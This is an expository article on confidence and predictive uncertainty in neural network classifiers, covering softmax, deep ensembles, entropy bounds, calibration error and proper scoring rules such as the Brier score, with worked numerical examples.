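# Predictive Uncertainty and Model Confidence in Neural Networks

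## What a neural network says about its own predictions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into a prediction. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a set of examples. A network that sorts inputs into classes usually gives every class a probability. Researchers use these probabilities to judge how far to rely on a prediction. Confidence usually means a score for one particular answer, while predictive uncertainty usually means a score for how widely the probabilities spread over all the possible answers.

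Many writers treat "uncertainty" and "confidence" as opposites. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the difference but uses them as antonyms for practical reasons. This is often harmless, but a model can become more uncertain in one sense without becoming less confident in another. It can also be both confident and certain when its prediction is wrong.

### From a photograph to a probability

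Johnson (2022), in *Linear Classifiers*, a lecture at the University of Michigan, works through a small case with a photo of a cat and three classes: cat, car and frog. A computer stores a photo as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 of them, one for each pixel in each of three colours. For each class, the classifier multiplies these numbers by a set of weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. That gives one raw score per class, which practitioners call a logit. (A deep network puts many layers of computation before this step, but its final layer usually has the same form.)

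Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises the number e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the total, which makes them sum to 1:

p(class k | image) = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
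|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
| frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, so the classifier labels the cat a car, with a probability of 0.87.

Training is meant to correct this sort of mistake. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right class, here −ln 0.13, or 2.04. Equal probabilities for the three classes would have given a loss of only ln 3, about 1.10, so the classifier did worse on this photo than a blind guess. But computing the loss requires the right label, which isn't available once the network is in use, so nothing in the computation compares the 0.87 with the truth.

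Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. A course page from Calvin University compares it to turning players' skill scores into chances of winning, where equal scores give equal chances, whatever the scores are. Halving all three of Johnson's logits lowers the probability of "car" to 0.70, and doubling them raises it to 0.98, but the predicted class stays the same. Two networks could therefore label every image in a test set identically, and so have the same accuracy, while one produces far higher probabilities than the other. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that accuracy is separate from how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

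### One network and many plausible networks

The three probabilities in the table form a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all possible outcomes for a given input. A single network produces one such distribution per input, but a different network trained on the same photos might have produced a different distribution for the same input.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, explain why this happens. Networks often have millions of weights and only thousands of training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. Ordinary training picks one setting and uses only that one to make predictions. Considering all the plausible settings instead gives a distribution over probability vectors rather than a single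 vector. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, call the single vector a first-order prediction and the distribution a second-order one.

There are two common ways to picture the set. The Bayesian way begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible setting of the weights before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then shifts probability toward the settings that fit the data, giving the posterior. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates the rule with a test for an infection that 0.1% of people have. If the test is right 80% of the time, a positive result raises the probability of infection to only about 0.4%, because far more healthy people than infected people test positive. With a neural network, the hypothesis is a complete setting of the weights w, and the evidence is the training data D.

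To get a prediction, one averages over all the settings:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Inside the integral, p(y | x, w) is the output for input x of a network with weights w, and p(w | D) is the posterior probability of those weights given the data D. The integral averages the networks' outputs, weighted by this probability, to give a single predictive distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers sample a limited number of weight settings and average their outputs.

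Lakshminarayanan and colleagues build an ensemble by training several networks, five by default, on the same data and averaging their predicted probabilities. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the examples in a different random order. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, but this made results worse, probably because each network trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

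Suppose three networks look at Johnson's cat. The first gives the probabilities above, and the other two are invented for the illustration.

| | cat | car | frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Network 2 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Network 3 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

Two of the three networks give "cat" the highest probability, but the average is highest for "car" because the first network gives "car" a probability of 0.87. Averaging probabilities can therefore produce a different answer from a majority vote. The ensemble is still wrong, but its probability for "car" is lower, at 0.53.

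The average also doesn't show how much the networks disagree. Three networks that each gave 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01 would produce the same bottom row despite agreeing perfectly. Measuring disagreement requires the individual networks' probabilities. The classifier in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for "car" in the table and would be zero for the three networks that agree.

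Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present theirs as non-Bayesian. They argue that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and hedges only until there is enough data to identify it, whereas an ensemble combines models and can help even when none of them is true. Wilson and Izmailov reply that a deep ensemble is a good approximation to the Bayesian integral. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that the ensemble's members converge as data accumulate, as a posterior does, which is not true of some other ways of combining models. When interpreting an ensemble's uncertainty estimates, this label matters less than how the members were built. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that the disagreement in a standard ensemble comes from random starting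 weights. The members share their data, labels and architecture, so a mistake that comes from any of these can appear in every member, and the ensemble then shows no disagreement.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the network trained on, so the same picture can be ordinary for one network and out-of-distribution for another. The correct class may still be among the network's options, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives a drawing of a dog. If the correct class is missing, as when the cat-car-frog classifier receives a picture of a ship, softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among cat, car and frog, because there is no option for "none of these".

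*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) observes that models tend to be confident on novel data rather than split probability evenly between classes, as one might hope. This matters for a self-driving car on a winding road along a cliff, for example, which needs to detect that its surroundings are unusual before it can hand control back to the driver.

Ensembles help to a limited extent. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them images of letters. The ensemble's probabilities spread out more on letters than on digits, as they should. But the members' predictions agreed most strongly on the letter I, which looks like a 1. This agreement is not evidence that the picture shows a digit. Valdenegro-Toro reports a similar result for a network trained on digits and then given pictures of clothing. Uncertainty was very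 low for some of the clothes and high for some of the digits.

### What people mean by the two words

"Confidence" has at least three common meanings. In work on classifiers, it usually means the probability the model assigns to the class it predicts, which is 0.87 for the mislabelled cat.

When a network predicts a quantity, confidence is often the level attached to an interval. Say a network predicts a blood measurement as a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Its 80% interval runs from about 87 to 113, and its 95% interval from about 80 to 120. Both intervals come from the same prediction. Someone chose the level, and raising it widens the interval but gives no new information about the model. As Valdenegro-Toro notes, a level of 100% would require an interval from minus infinity to infinity, which is useless.

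Confidence can also mean a percentage that a language model writes about its own answer, such as "I am 90% sure". The model generates this percentage one fragment of text at a time, like the rest of its reply, and nothing in that process forces it to equal the probability that the model assigns to the answer.

"Uncertainty" also has several meanings. It can mean the spread of a predictive distribution, which is near zero when one class has almost all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally probable. It can mean disagreement between networks, which can't be measured from a single probability vector. It can also mean the chance that the answer is wrong. A common estimate of that chance is 1 minus the probability of the predicted class, which gives 0.13 for the cat photo. This estimate is only as accurate as the probability used to calculate it.

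A rise in one of these quantities sometimes requires a fall in another. For example, when a probability rises, 1 minus that probability must fall. An interval's level and width rise together. Spread and disagreement can change independently, as in the three networks above.

Experiments are needed to show when any of these scores tracks error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares two image classifiers, H-CNN VGG16 and GoogLeNet, using entropy, a standard measure of spread. In H-CNN VGG16, entropy was low for correct predictions and high for incorrect ones, with a clear separation. In GoogLeNet, the gap was smaller and entropy was higher even for correct predictions. The paper credits GoogLeNet with putting reliability first because it expresses more uncertainty. That seems generous, since finding errors depends on the gap between right and wrong answers, which was larger in H-CNN VGG16.

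### Where the difference matters

The simplest use of these scores is to decide when a network should decline to answer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues accept a prediction only when the probability of the predicted class passes a threshold, and otherwise suggest relying on a simpler model or a person. This works to the extent that the wrong predictions fall below the threshold. The best score depends on the task. Hofman and colleagues tested many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found that an ordinary single network was hard to beat at deciding which predictions to withhold, but that ensembles and several other methods were clearly better at spotting unfamiliar images.

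In breast screening, a model can leave the exams it is uncertain about to radiologists. Dutch researchers tested such a hybrid scheme on 41,469 past mammograms from 15,522 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. For each exam, an AI model estimated the probability of malignancy and its own uncertainty. When the model was highly certain, a low probability meant a normal result and a high probability meant recalling the woman for more tests, according to Healthcare in Europe. Two radiologists read all the other exams. With entropy as the uncertainty score, the scheme found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 exams, similar to the usual reading by two radiologists. The radiologists' workload fell by about 38%, as Radiology Business' *‘Hybrid’ AI reading strategy cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by nearly 40%* reports. Any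 such rule would miss a cancer that the model confidently calls normal, because no radiologist would look at that exam. Because the study used past exams, it also can't show how radiologists would read if they saw only the uncertain cases.

Choosing which data to label calls for a different kind of score, because the spread of a model's predicted probabilities alone doesn't show whether more labels would improve the prediction. In active learning, a model starts with a few labelled examples, and its developers pay for labels on the inputs that seem most useful. The model may give cat and dog equal probability for a blurred photo that could be either, however many labels the developers buy. It may also do so for a clear photo of a cat if the training set held very few cats, but in that case more labels would help.

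Reward models are neural networks trained on human preferences between responses. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores a strange response too high, training will push the language model towards it, so a warning that the score is unreliable would be valuable. But a typical reward model outputs a single number for each response, with no class probabilities to inspect, and a high reward does not indicate high confidence in that reward.

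## Confidence in one answer and uncertainty over all answers

The cat photo that the classifier labelled a car has three confidences, 0.87 for "car", 0.13 for "cat" and almost 0 for "frog", but only one predictive uncertainty.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, write uncertainty as U(x), a function of the input x alone, and confidence as C(x, y), a function of the input and one particular answer y. Changing the proposed answer from "car" to "cat" for the same photo changes C but can't change U.

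### The common measures

The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, p(y | x). Another is the gap between that probability and the probability of the answer's strongest rival:

C(x, y) = p(y | x) − max p(y′ | x), where y′ ranges over the other answers

For the cat photo, the gap is 0.74 for "car" and −0.74 for "cat". Lin and colleagues calculate confidence in a language model's reply by multiplying the probabilities of its text fragments, each given the fragments before it. A reply of three fragments with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a confidence of about 0.65.

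Writers differ on whether a confidence score has to lie between 0 and 1. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) includes that range in its definition. Valdenegro-Toro allows other scales, as long as a higher value generally means the prediction is more likely to be correct.

The usual uncertainty score for a classifier is entropy:

U(x) = −Σ p(k | x) ln p(k | x), summed over all classes k

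The term −ln p is large for an improbable class and zero for a class with probability 1. Entropy is the average of this term over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. When n classes are equally probable, the entropy is ln n, so raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of equally probable classes. The prediction for the cat photo has an entropy of 0.39 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms), which corresponds to about 1.5 classes.

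When the network predicts a quantity, the usual uncertainty score is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) or its square root, the standard deviation. Variance doesn't suit classes such as cat and frog, because there is no numerical distance between them. Someone could number the classes 1, 2 and 3 and compute a variance, but the result would depend on the numbering.

Valdenegro-Toro also lists 1 minus the top probability as an uncertainty measure. This is a legitimate U(x), even though it uses the probability of only one class. Under the rule "predict the most probable class", the input x determines the answer, so the confidence in that answer is a function of x alone, and so is 1 minus that confidence.

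### Opposites or separate things

*A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) describes confidence and uncertainty as two facets of a single principle, with higher confidence corresponding to lower uncertainty. However, it expresses confidence as a function of both the input and the prediction.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, object that this view blurs two concepts. They accept half of it: low uncertainty means that one class dominates, so confidence in that class is high. They reject the other half, because the probabilities of the remaining classes also contribute to uncertainty, and a high top probability doesn't fix them. (The bounds below show how much room it leaves.)

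Several other works on language models also distinguish confidence from uncertainty. *Confidence over Time* (2026) notes that the literature often uses the terms interchangeably although they refer to distinct concepts, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them closely related yet distinct. The notation is less consistent. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* writes U(x) for uncertainty about a question and U(x, y) for uncertainty about a specific answer, so its U(x, y) corresponds to Lin and colleagues' C(x, y), except that higher values mean less confidence.

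*Rethinking the Uncertainty* (2024) argues that a high confidence score does not always mean low uncertainty. In one of its examples, a model is asked what would have happened if the US had lost the War of Independence, and it may answer with great certainty although no definitive answer exists. But if the model puts 0.95 of its probability on one reply, its predictive distribution is narrow, so U(x) is fairly low as well. The example shows a real but different problem, which is that the model's probabilities do not reflect the high uncertainty in the question itself.

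### Two classes

With two classes, the top probability p determines everything. The other class has probability 1 − p, and the entropy is

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With two classes and a top probability of p, the slope of the entropy is ln((1 − p)/p). This is negative whenever p is above one half, so entropy falls as the top probability rises, from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.61 at 0.7, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99. The gap between the two class probabilities is 2p − 1, which rises with p. Top probability, entropy and gap therefore all rank two-class predictions by confidence in the same order.

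With two classes, entropy falls as confidence in the model's favoured answer rises, but this relationship doesn't hold for every answer. Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays raises its probability of pneumonia from 0.1 to 0.4. Its confidence in "pneumonia" rises, and so does entropy, from 0.33 to 0.67, while its confidence in "no pneumonia", the answer it favours, falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A doctor who asks how confident the model is in a particular diagnosis may therefore see confidence and uncertainty rise together.

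### Three or more classes

With more classes, the link can break even for the favoured answer. Here are two predictions over five classes:

| Prediction | Top probability | Entropy | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 1.23 | 3.4 |

The prediction with a top probability of 0.6 is both more confident and more uncertain than the even split between two classes. Its top class has a higher probability, but the other four classes all remain possible, while the even split excludes three classes.

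How far can entropy stray from the top probability? The answer comes from splitting the entropy into two parts. Let p be the top probability among K classes, and let q be the distribution over the other K − 1 classes once their probabilities have been divided by 1 − p so that they sum to 1. Each of those classes then has probability (1 − p) times its share in q. Substituting this into the entropy formula and collecting terms gives

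U(x) = h(p) + (1 − p) H(q)

The term h(p) is the entropy of the question "is it the top class or not?". H(q) is the entropy of the question "if not, which one is it?", and it counts only to the extent that the top class might be wrong. Fixing p fixes everything here except H(q). The lowest possible value of H(q) is 0, when a single rival has all the remaining probability. The highest is ln(K − 1), when the rivals share it equally. So for p of at least one half,

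h(p) ≤ U(x) ≤ h(p) + (1 − p) ln(K − 1)

Of the two five-class predictions, the even split has the lowest entropy possible at p = 0.5, and the other has the highest possible at p = 0.6, which is 0.67 + 0.4 × ln 4, or 1.23.

| Top probability | Lowest entropy | Highest, 5 classes | Highest, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 4.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 3.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.88 |
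| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The range of possible entropies for a given top probability narrows as that probability approaches 1 and widens as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, a prediction can have a top probability of 0.93 and still have a higher entropy than an even split between two classes. The range is even wider for free text, where every reply a language model could write counts as a class. If one reply has probability 0.9 and the rest is spread evenly over 10²⁰ others, the entropy is 4.9 nats, about the same as for an even split among nearly 140 replies.

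Entropy also sets a lower bound on the top probability, and this bound doesn't depend on the number of classes. Entropy is the average of −ln p over the classes, weighted by p, so it can't be lower than the smallest −ln p, which belongs to the top class. The top probability is therefore at least e to the power of minus the entropy. For example, an entropy of 0.1 guarantees a top probability of at least 0.90. This bound is the exact form of the asymmetry that Huang and colleagues describe, in which low entropy always implies high confidence, but high confidence implies low entropy only when the number of classes is small or the confidence is very close to 1.

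The lower bound needs a different formula when p is below one half. If the top class has probability 0.3, the remaining 0.7 can't all go to one other class, because that class would then be the top one. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, give the general rule, which they trace to earlier work by Kovalevsky and by Tebbe and Dwyer. Entropy is lowest when as many classes as possible have probability p and one more has the remainder. For p = 0.3, that distribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), with an entropy of 1.31. Using h(p) would give 0.61, which is lower than the entropy of any distribution with that top probability.

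### What the room between the bounds means

Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, derive the same two bounds for medical image classifiers, but state the lower one without restricting p to at least one half. They interpret an entropy near the lower bound as a conflict between a few diagnoses, with the others excluded. Near the upper bound, the model has not excluded any alternative. The top probability alone can't distinguish these cases, although a doctor might order different tests for them.

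Xu and colleagues then use training to remove this freedom. They choose a confidence threshold and set a target curve that follows the lower bound above the threshold and the upper bound below it. Their training loss pushes correct, confident predictions towards the lower bound and wrong, unconfident ones towards the upper bound.

This may make the scores easier for clinicians to read, but a classifier that matched the curve everywhere would have exactly one entropy for each top probability, so its entropy would add no information beyond that probability. And when a prediction is wrong and below the threshold, the target assigns equal probability to every other diagnosis, even those that the scan rules out.

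In practice, trained classifiers often produce only a small part of the permitted range of confidence and entropy combinations. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that represent their own ignorance, plotted entropy against confidence for image classifiers and found a close correlation on both familiar and unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, most predictions had high confidence and low entropy. The bounds make this pairing unsurprising, because entropy can vary very little when the top probability is near 1. The thesis also measured the width of a credal set, which is a set of probability vectors treated as plausible, and found that this width did not correlate with confidence.

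A close correlation between entropy and top probability on one test set is weak evidence that the two are interchangeable, because it may only show that most of the inputs were easy. The two scores differ most on hard inputs with many possible answers, which is also where people most want a warning.

### A framework from measurement science

Scientists who measure a length report a value and a standard deviation. The label "forest" that a classifier assigns to a satellite pixel has no standard deviation, because the difference between a wrong label and the correct one isn't a number. The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, does not define the concepts needed to evaluate uncertainty for categories like these.

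In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) propose treating the full list of class probabilities as the complete statement of uncertainty, and any single number as a summary of it. They keep the top probability, which they call confidence, separate from the uncertainty score. Most of them work at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

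One set of requirements for an uncertainty score is that it is never negative, is zero when one class has a probability of 1, and is greatest when all classes are equally probable. Dividing the score by its maximum possible value puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then compare several scores on two six-class predictions with the same top probability. In the first, the other five classes share the remaining probability equally, while in the second, one of them has a probability close to the top one. The gaps below are calculated from the probabilities, and the other scores are the ones they report.

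| Score | Even rest: (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | Close rival: (0.5, 0.46, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap to the runner-up | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Entropy, rescaled | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Wilcox's variation ratio | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation from the mode | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Coefficient of nominal variation | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Wilcox's variation ratio rescales 1 minus the top probability, so it has the same value for both predictions. The standard deviation from the mode uses the difference between each class's probability and the top probability. The coefficient of nominal variation measures how close the whole prediction is to an even split across the classes.

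The even-rest prediction is far more confident than the close-rival prediction when measured by the gap, but also far more uncertain when measured by entropy. Bilson and colleagues acknowledge that the best class is more obvious in the even-rest prediction. Entropy is lower for the close-rival prediction because two classes hold 0.96 of its probability. Their framework lets a classifier give a pair of classes as its answer, and "one of the top two" would then have a confidence of 0.96 in the close-rival case and only 0.60 in the even-rest case.

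They don't choose a single best score. The standard deviation from the mode uses both the top probability and the rest, but it gives the two examples nearly the same value. The coefficient of nominal variation separates them better, but it doesn't use the top probability explicitly. They also consider the two-class prediction (0.75, 0.25), which lies halfway between certainty and an even split. Rescaled entropy gives it 0.81, while the other three scores in the table give it 0.50. This difference matters if people read the score as a percentage, but not if they only rank two-class predictions, because all of these scores rank them in the same order.

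The three requirements are also weaker than they seem, because Wilcox's variation ratio meets all of them even though it is just one minus the confidence. The framework would exclude it if it also required the score to depend on every class's probability, but it doesn't.

People seem to judge their confidence in a choice more by the gap in probability between the best and second-best options than by the probability of the best option alone. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, had people sort visual stimuli into three categories and report their confidence, and this gap explained the reports better. Almost all earlier experiments used two options, where the top probability determines the gap, so they could not have shown this. If a model's second option is almost as probable as its first, a user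 who sees "50% confident" may therefore expect a clearer favourite than the model has.

### When the answer is a number

Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's temperature as a bell curve centred on 20 °C, and someone proposes 22 °C as the answer. For this case, Lin and colleagues use the variance as the uncertainty score, and suggest as a confidence score

C(x, y) = −|y − mean| / standard deviation

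This confidence score is minus the number of standard deviations between the answer and the mean. For a forecast centred on 20 °C, an answer of 22 °C scores −2 if the standard deviation is 1 degree and −0.5 if it is 4 degrees. The wider forecast is more uncertain, but confidence in 22 °C is higher because the narrow forecast nearly excludes that temperature.

The height of the curve, called the density, is another possible confidence score. At the mean, it equals about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, so it falls as the forecast widens. At 22 °C, which is away from the mean, it rises and then falls as the forecast widens.

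| Standard deviation | Score of 22 °C | Density at 22 °C | Density at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.054 | 0.399 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.121 | 0.199 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| 8 | −0.25 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

The density at 22 °C is greatest when the standard deviation is 2 °C, which is the answer's distance from the mean. Widening the curve up to that point raises the density at 22 °C. Widening it further lowers the density there and at other temperatures near the mean, because more of the probability moves to temperatures farther away.

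The distance score gives the mean a 0 at every standard deviation, so it doesn't indicate whether the network's best guess is precise or vague. The density does, but it depends on the units, and switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would divide every density by 1.8. The probability that the temperature is within 1 °C of the answer is easy to interpret. As the standard deviation goes from 1 to 4 °C, this probability falls from 0.68 to 0.20 for 20 °C and rises slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17, for 22 °C.

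The formula needs the absolute value bars, which make the distance positive. Huang and colleagues omit them in the same example. Without them, an answer of 18 °C would score +2 at a standard deviation of 1, higher than the mean's score of 0, and 10 °C would score even higher.

### Which claims hold, and which score a task needs

Whether higher uncertainty means lower confidence therefore depends on which pair of scores is used. The bell-curve rows below assume that the mean does not change.

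| Confidence score | Uncertainty score | As uncertainty rises, confidence... |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 1 minus top probability | always falls |
| Top probability or gap, two classes | Entropy | always falls |
| Top probability or gap, three or more classes | Entropy | can fall or rise |
| Probability of an answer that stays below 0.5, two classes | Entropy | always rises |
| Density at the mean of a bell curve | Standard deviation | always falls |
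| Density at another fixed answer | Standard deviation | rises, then falls |
| Distance score of another fixed answer | Standard deviation | always rises |

The probability of an answer is the natural score for deciding whether to accept or reject it. If the five-class probabilities above are accurate, the favoured answer is wrong 50% of the time for the even split and 40% of the time for the prediction with 0.6 at the top. A rule that rejected the prediction with higher entropy would keep the even split, whose answer is more likely to be wrong. Of the two scores, only confidence can be used to choose between several answers to the same question, because U(x) is the same for all of them. Lin and colleagues found that confidence predicted whether a given response was correct more reliably than uncertainty did.

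U(x) is useful when there is no answer yet. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* estimates whether a model can handle a question before it generates any text. A system can then look up documents or pass the question to a larger model without first generating a long reply it would throw away.

Entropy also suits cases where someone will investigate further, because it reflects how much is left to find out. For the even split, one yes-or-no question identifies the class. The prediction with 0.6 at the top is more confident, but it takes 1.8 questions on average to resolve. The best strategy there is to ask about the top class first and, if the answer is no, halve the remaining four classes twice.

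When developers choose which inputs to label, the better score depends on what they want to improve. The top probability and the gap between the top two probabilities are suited to reducing wrong predictions, while entropy is suited to improving the probabilities across all classes. Comparisons of these scores have given mixed results.

Some tasks need all the class probabilities, not a single score. Bilson and colleagues recommend passing them all on when, for example, land cover maps are used in national estimates of greenhouse gas emissions. Suppose a pixel has a 0.6 chance of being forest that stores 100 tonnes of carbon and a 0.4 chance of being grassland that stores 20 (invented figures). The expected amount is 68 tonnes. That figure can't be calculated from the label "forest" with a confidence of 0.6, or from an entropy of 0.67, because neither shows what the pixel would be if it weren't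 forest.

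## Whether confidence matches the rate of being right

The estimate of 68 tonnes of carbon for the satellite pixel depends on the classifier's probability of 0.6 for forest. If only 40% of the pixels given that probability are forest, the group averages 52 tonnes per pixel, and a national total based on the classifier's probabilities will be too high. Detecting such an error requires comparing the probabilities with the true labels of examples that the network did not train on.

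A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right, and the same should hold at every other level:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A classifier is overconfident if its answers are right less often than this, and underconfident if they are right more often.

### Expected calibration error

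A test set rarely contains many answers with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as all those between 0.8 and 0.9. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a classifier gives 200 answers at two levels of confidence.

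| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Half the answers have a gap of 0.10 and the other half have none, so the ECE is 0.05.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If 70 of the answers at 0.6 had been right, both gaps would be 0.10, and so would the ECE. But a single wide bin holding all 200 answers would have an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.75, for an ECE of 0. Narrow bins hold fewer answers, so chance alone can produce large gaps. In a bin with ten answers at 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a gap of about 0.10 on average. Reducing that gap to 0.01 takes about 1,000 answers in the bin, so small test sets make well-calibrated classifiers look worse calibrated than they are.

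A model can also have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Anyone who knows a model's accuracy could get the same ECE by reporting that accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

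### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster reports the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the reported probability p and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

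The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q, so reporting any other value makes the expected score worse.

Some reasonable-looking losses lack this property. Using the absolute difference instead of the squared one rewards overconfidence, because a forecaster who knows that the chance is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1.

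The log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. Its main difference from the Brier score is the penalty for confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6 and one at 0.9999 has a log loss of 9.2, while the Brier score for a single answer never exceeds 1.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, the first such split of any score according to *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023). Let f(p) be the share of right answers among those with confidence p, and let b be the share of right answers overall. Then

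Brier score = average of (p − f(p))² − average of (f(p) − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term is the calibration term, which is zero for a calibrated model. The term after the minus sign, called resolution, is large when the accuracy at different confidence levels differs a lot from the overall accuracy. The last term is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on the base rate b. Forecasters usually call it "uncertainty", as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) does, but it is unrelated to the spread of any single prediction.

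Here are four models that are each right 70% of the time:

| Confidence scores | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 (80% right) and 0.6 (60% right) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 (90% right) and 0.5 (50% right) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0 for right answers, 1 for wrong ones | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |

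The model with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 has a worse ECE than the one that always gives 0.7, but a slightly better Brier score, because its scores carry some information about which answers are right. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful if its Brier score is lower than the base-rate term, which means that its resolution exceeds its calibration term.

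*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so a classifier whose scores are always exactly wrong, as in the bottom row, has the maximum possible resolution. Its scores separate right from wrong answers perfectly, and subtracting each score from 1 would fix them.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to other strictly proper scores and to outcomes with more than two values. For the log loss, the base-rate term is the entropy of the base rate, which is 0.61 nats here.

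### Overconfident networks and a one-number correction

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared LeNet, an older 5-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. Most of the other networks they tested, on images and on text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

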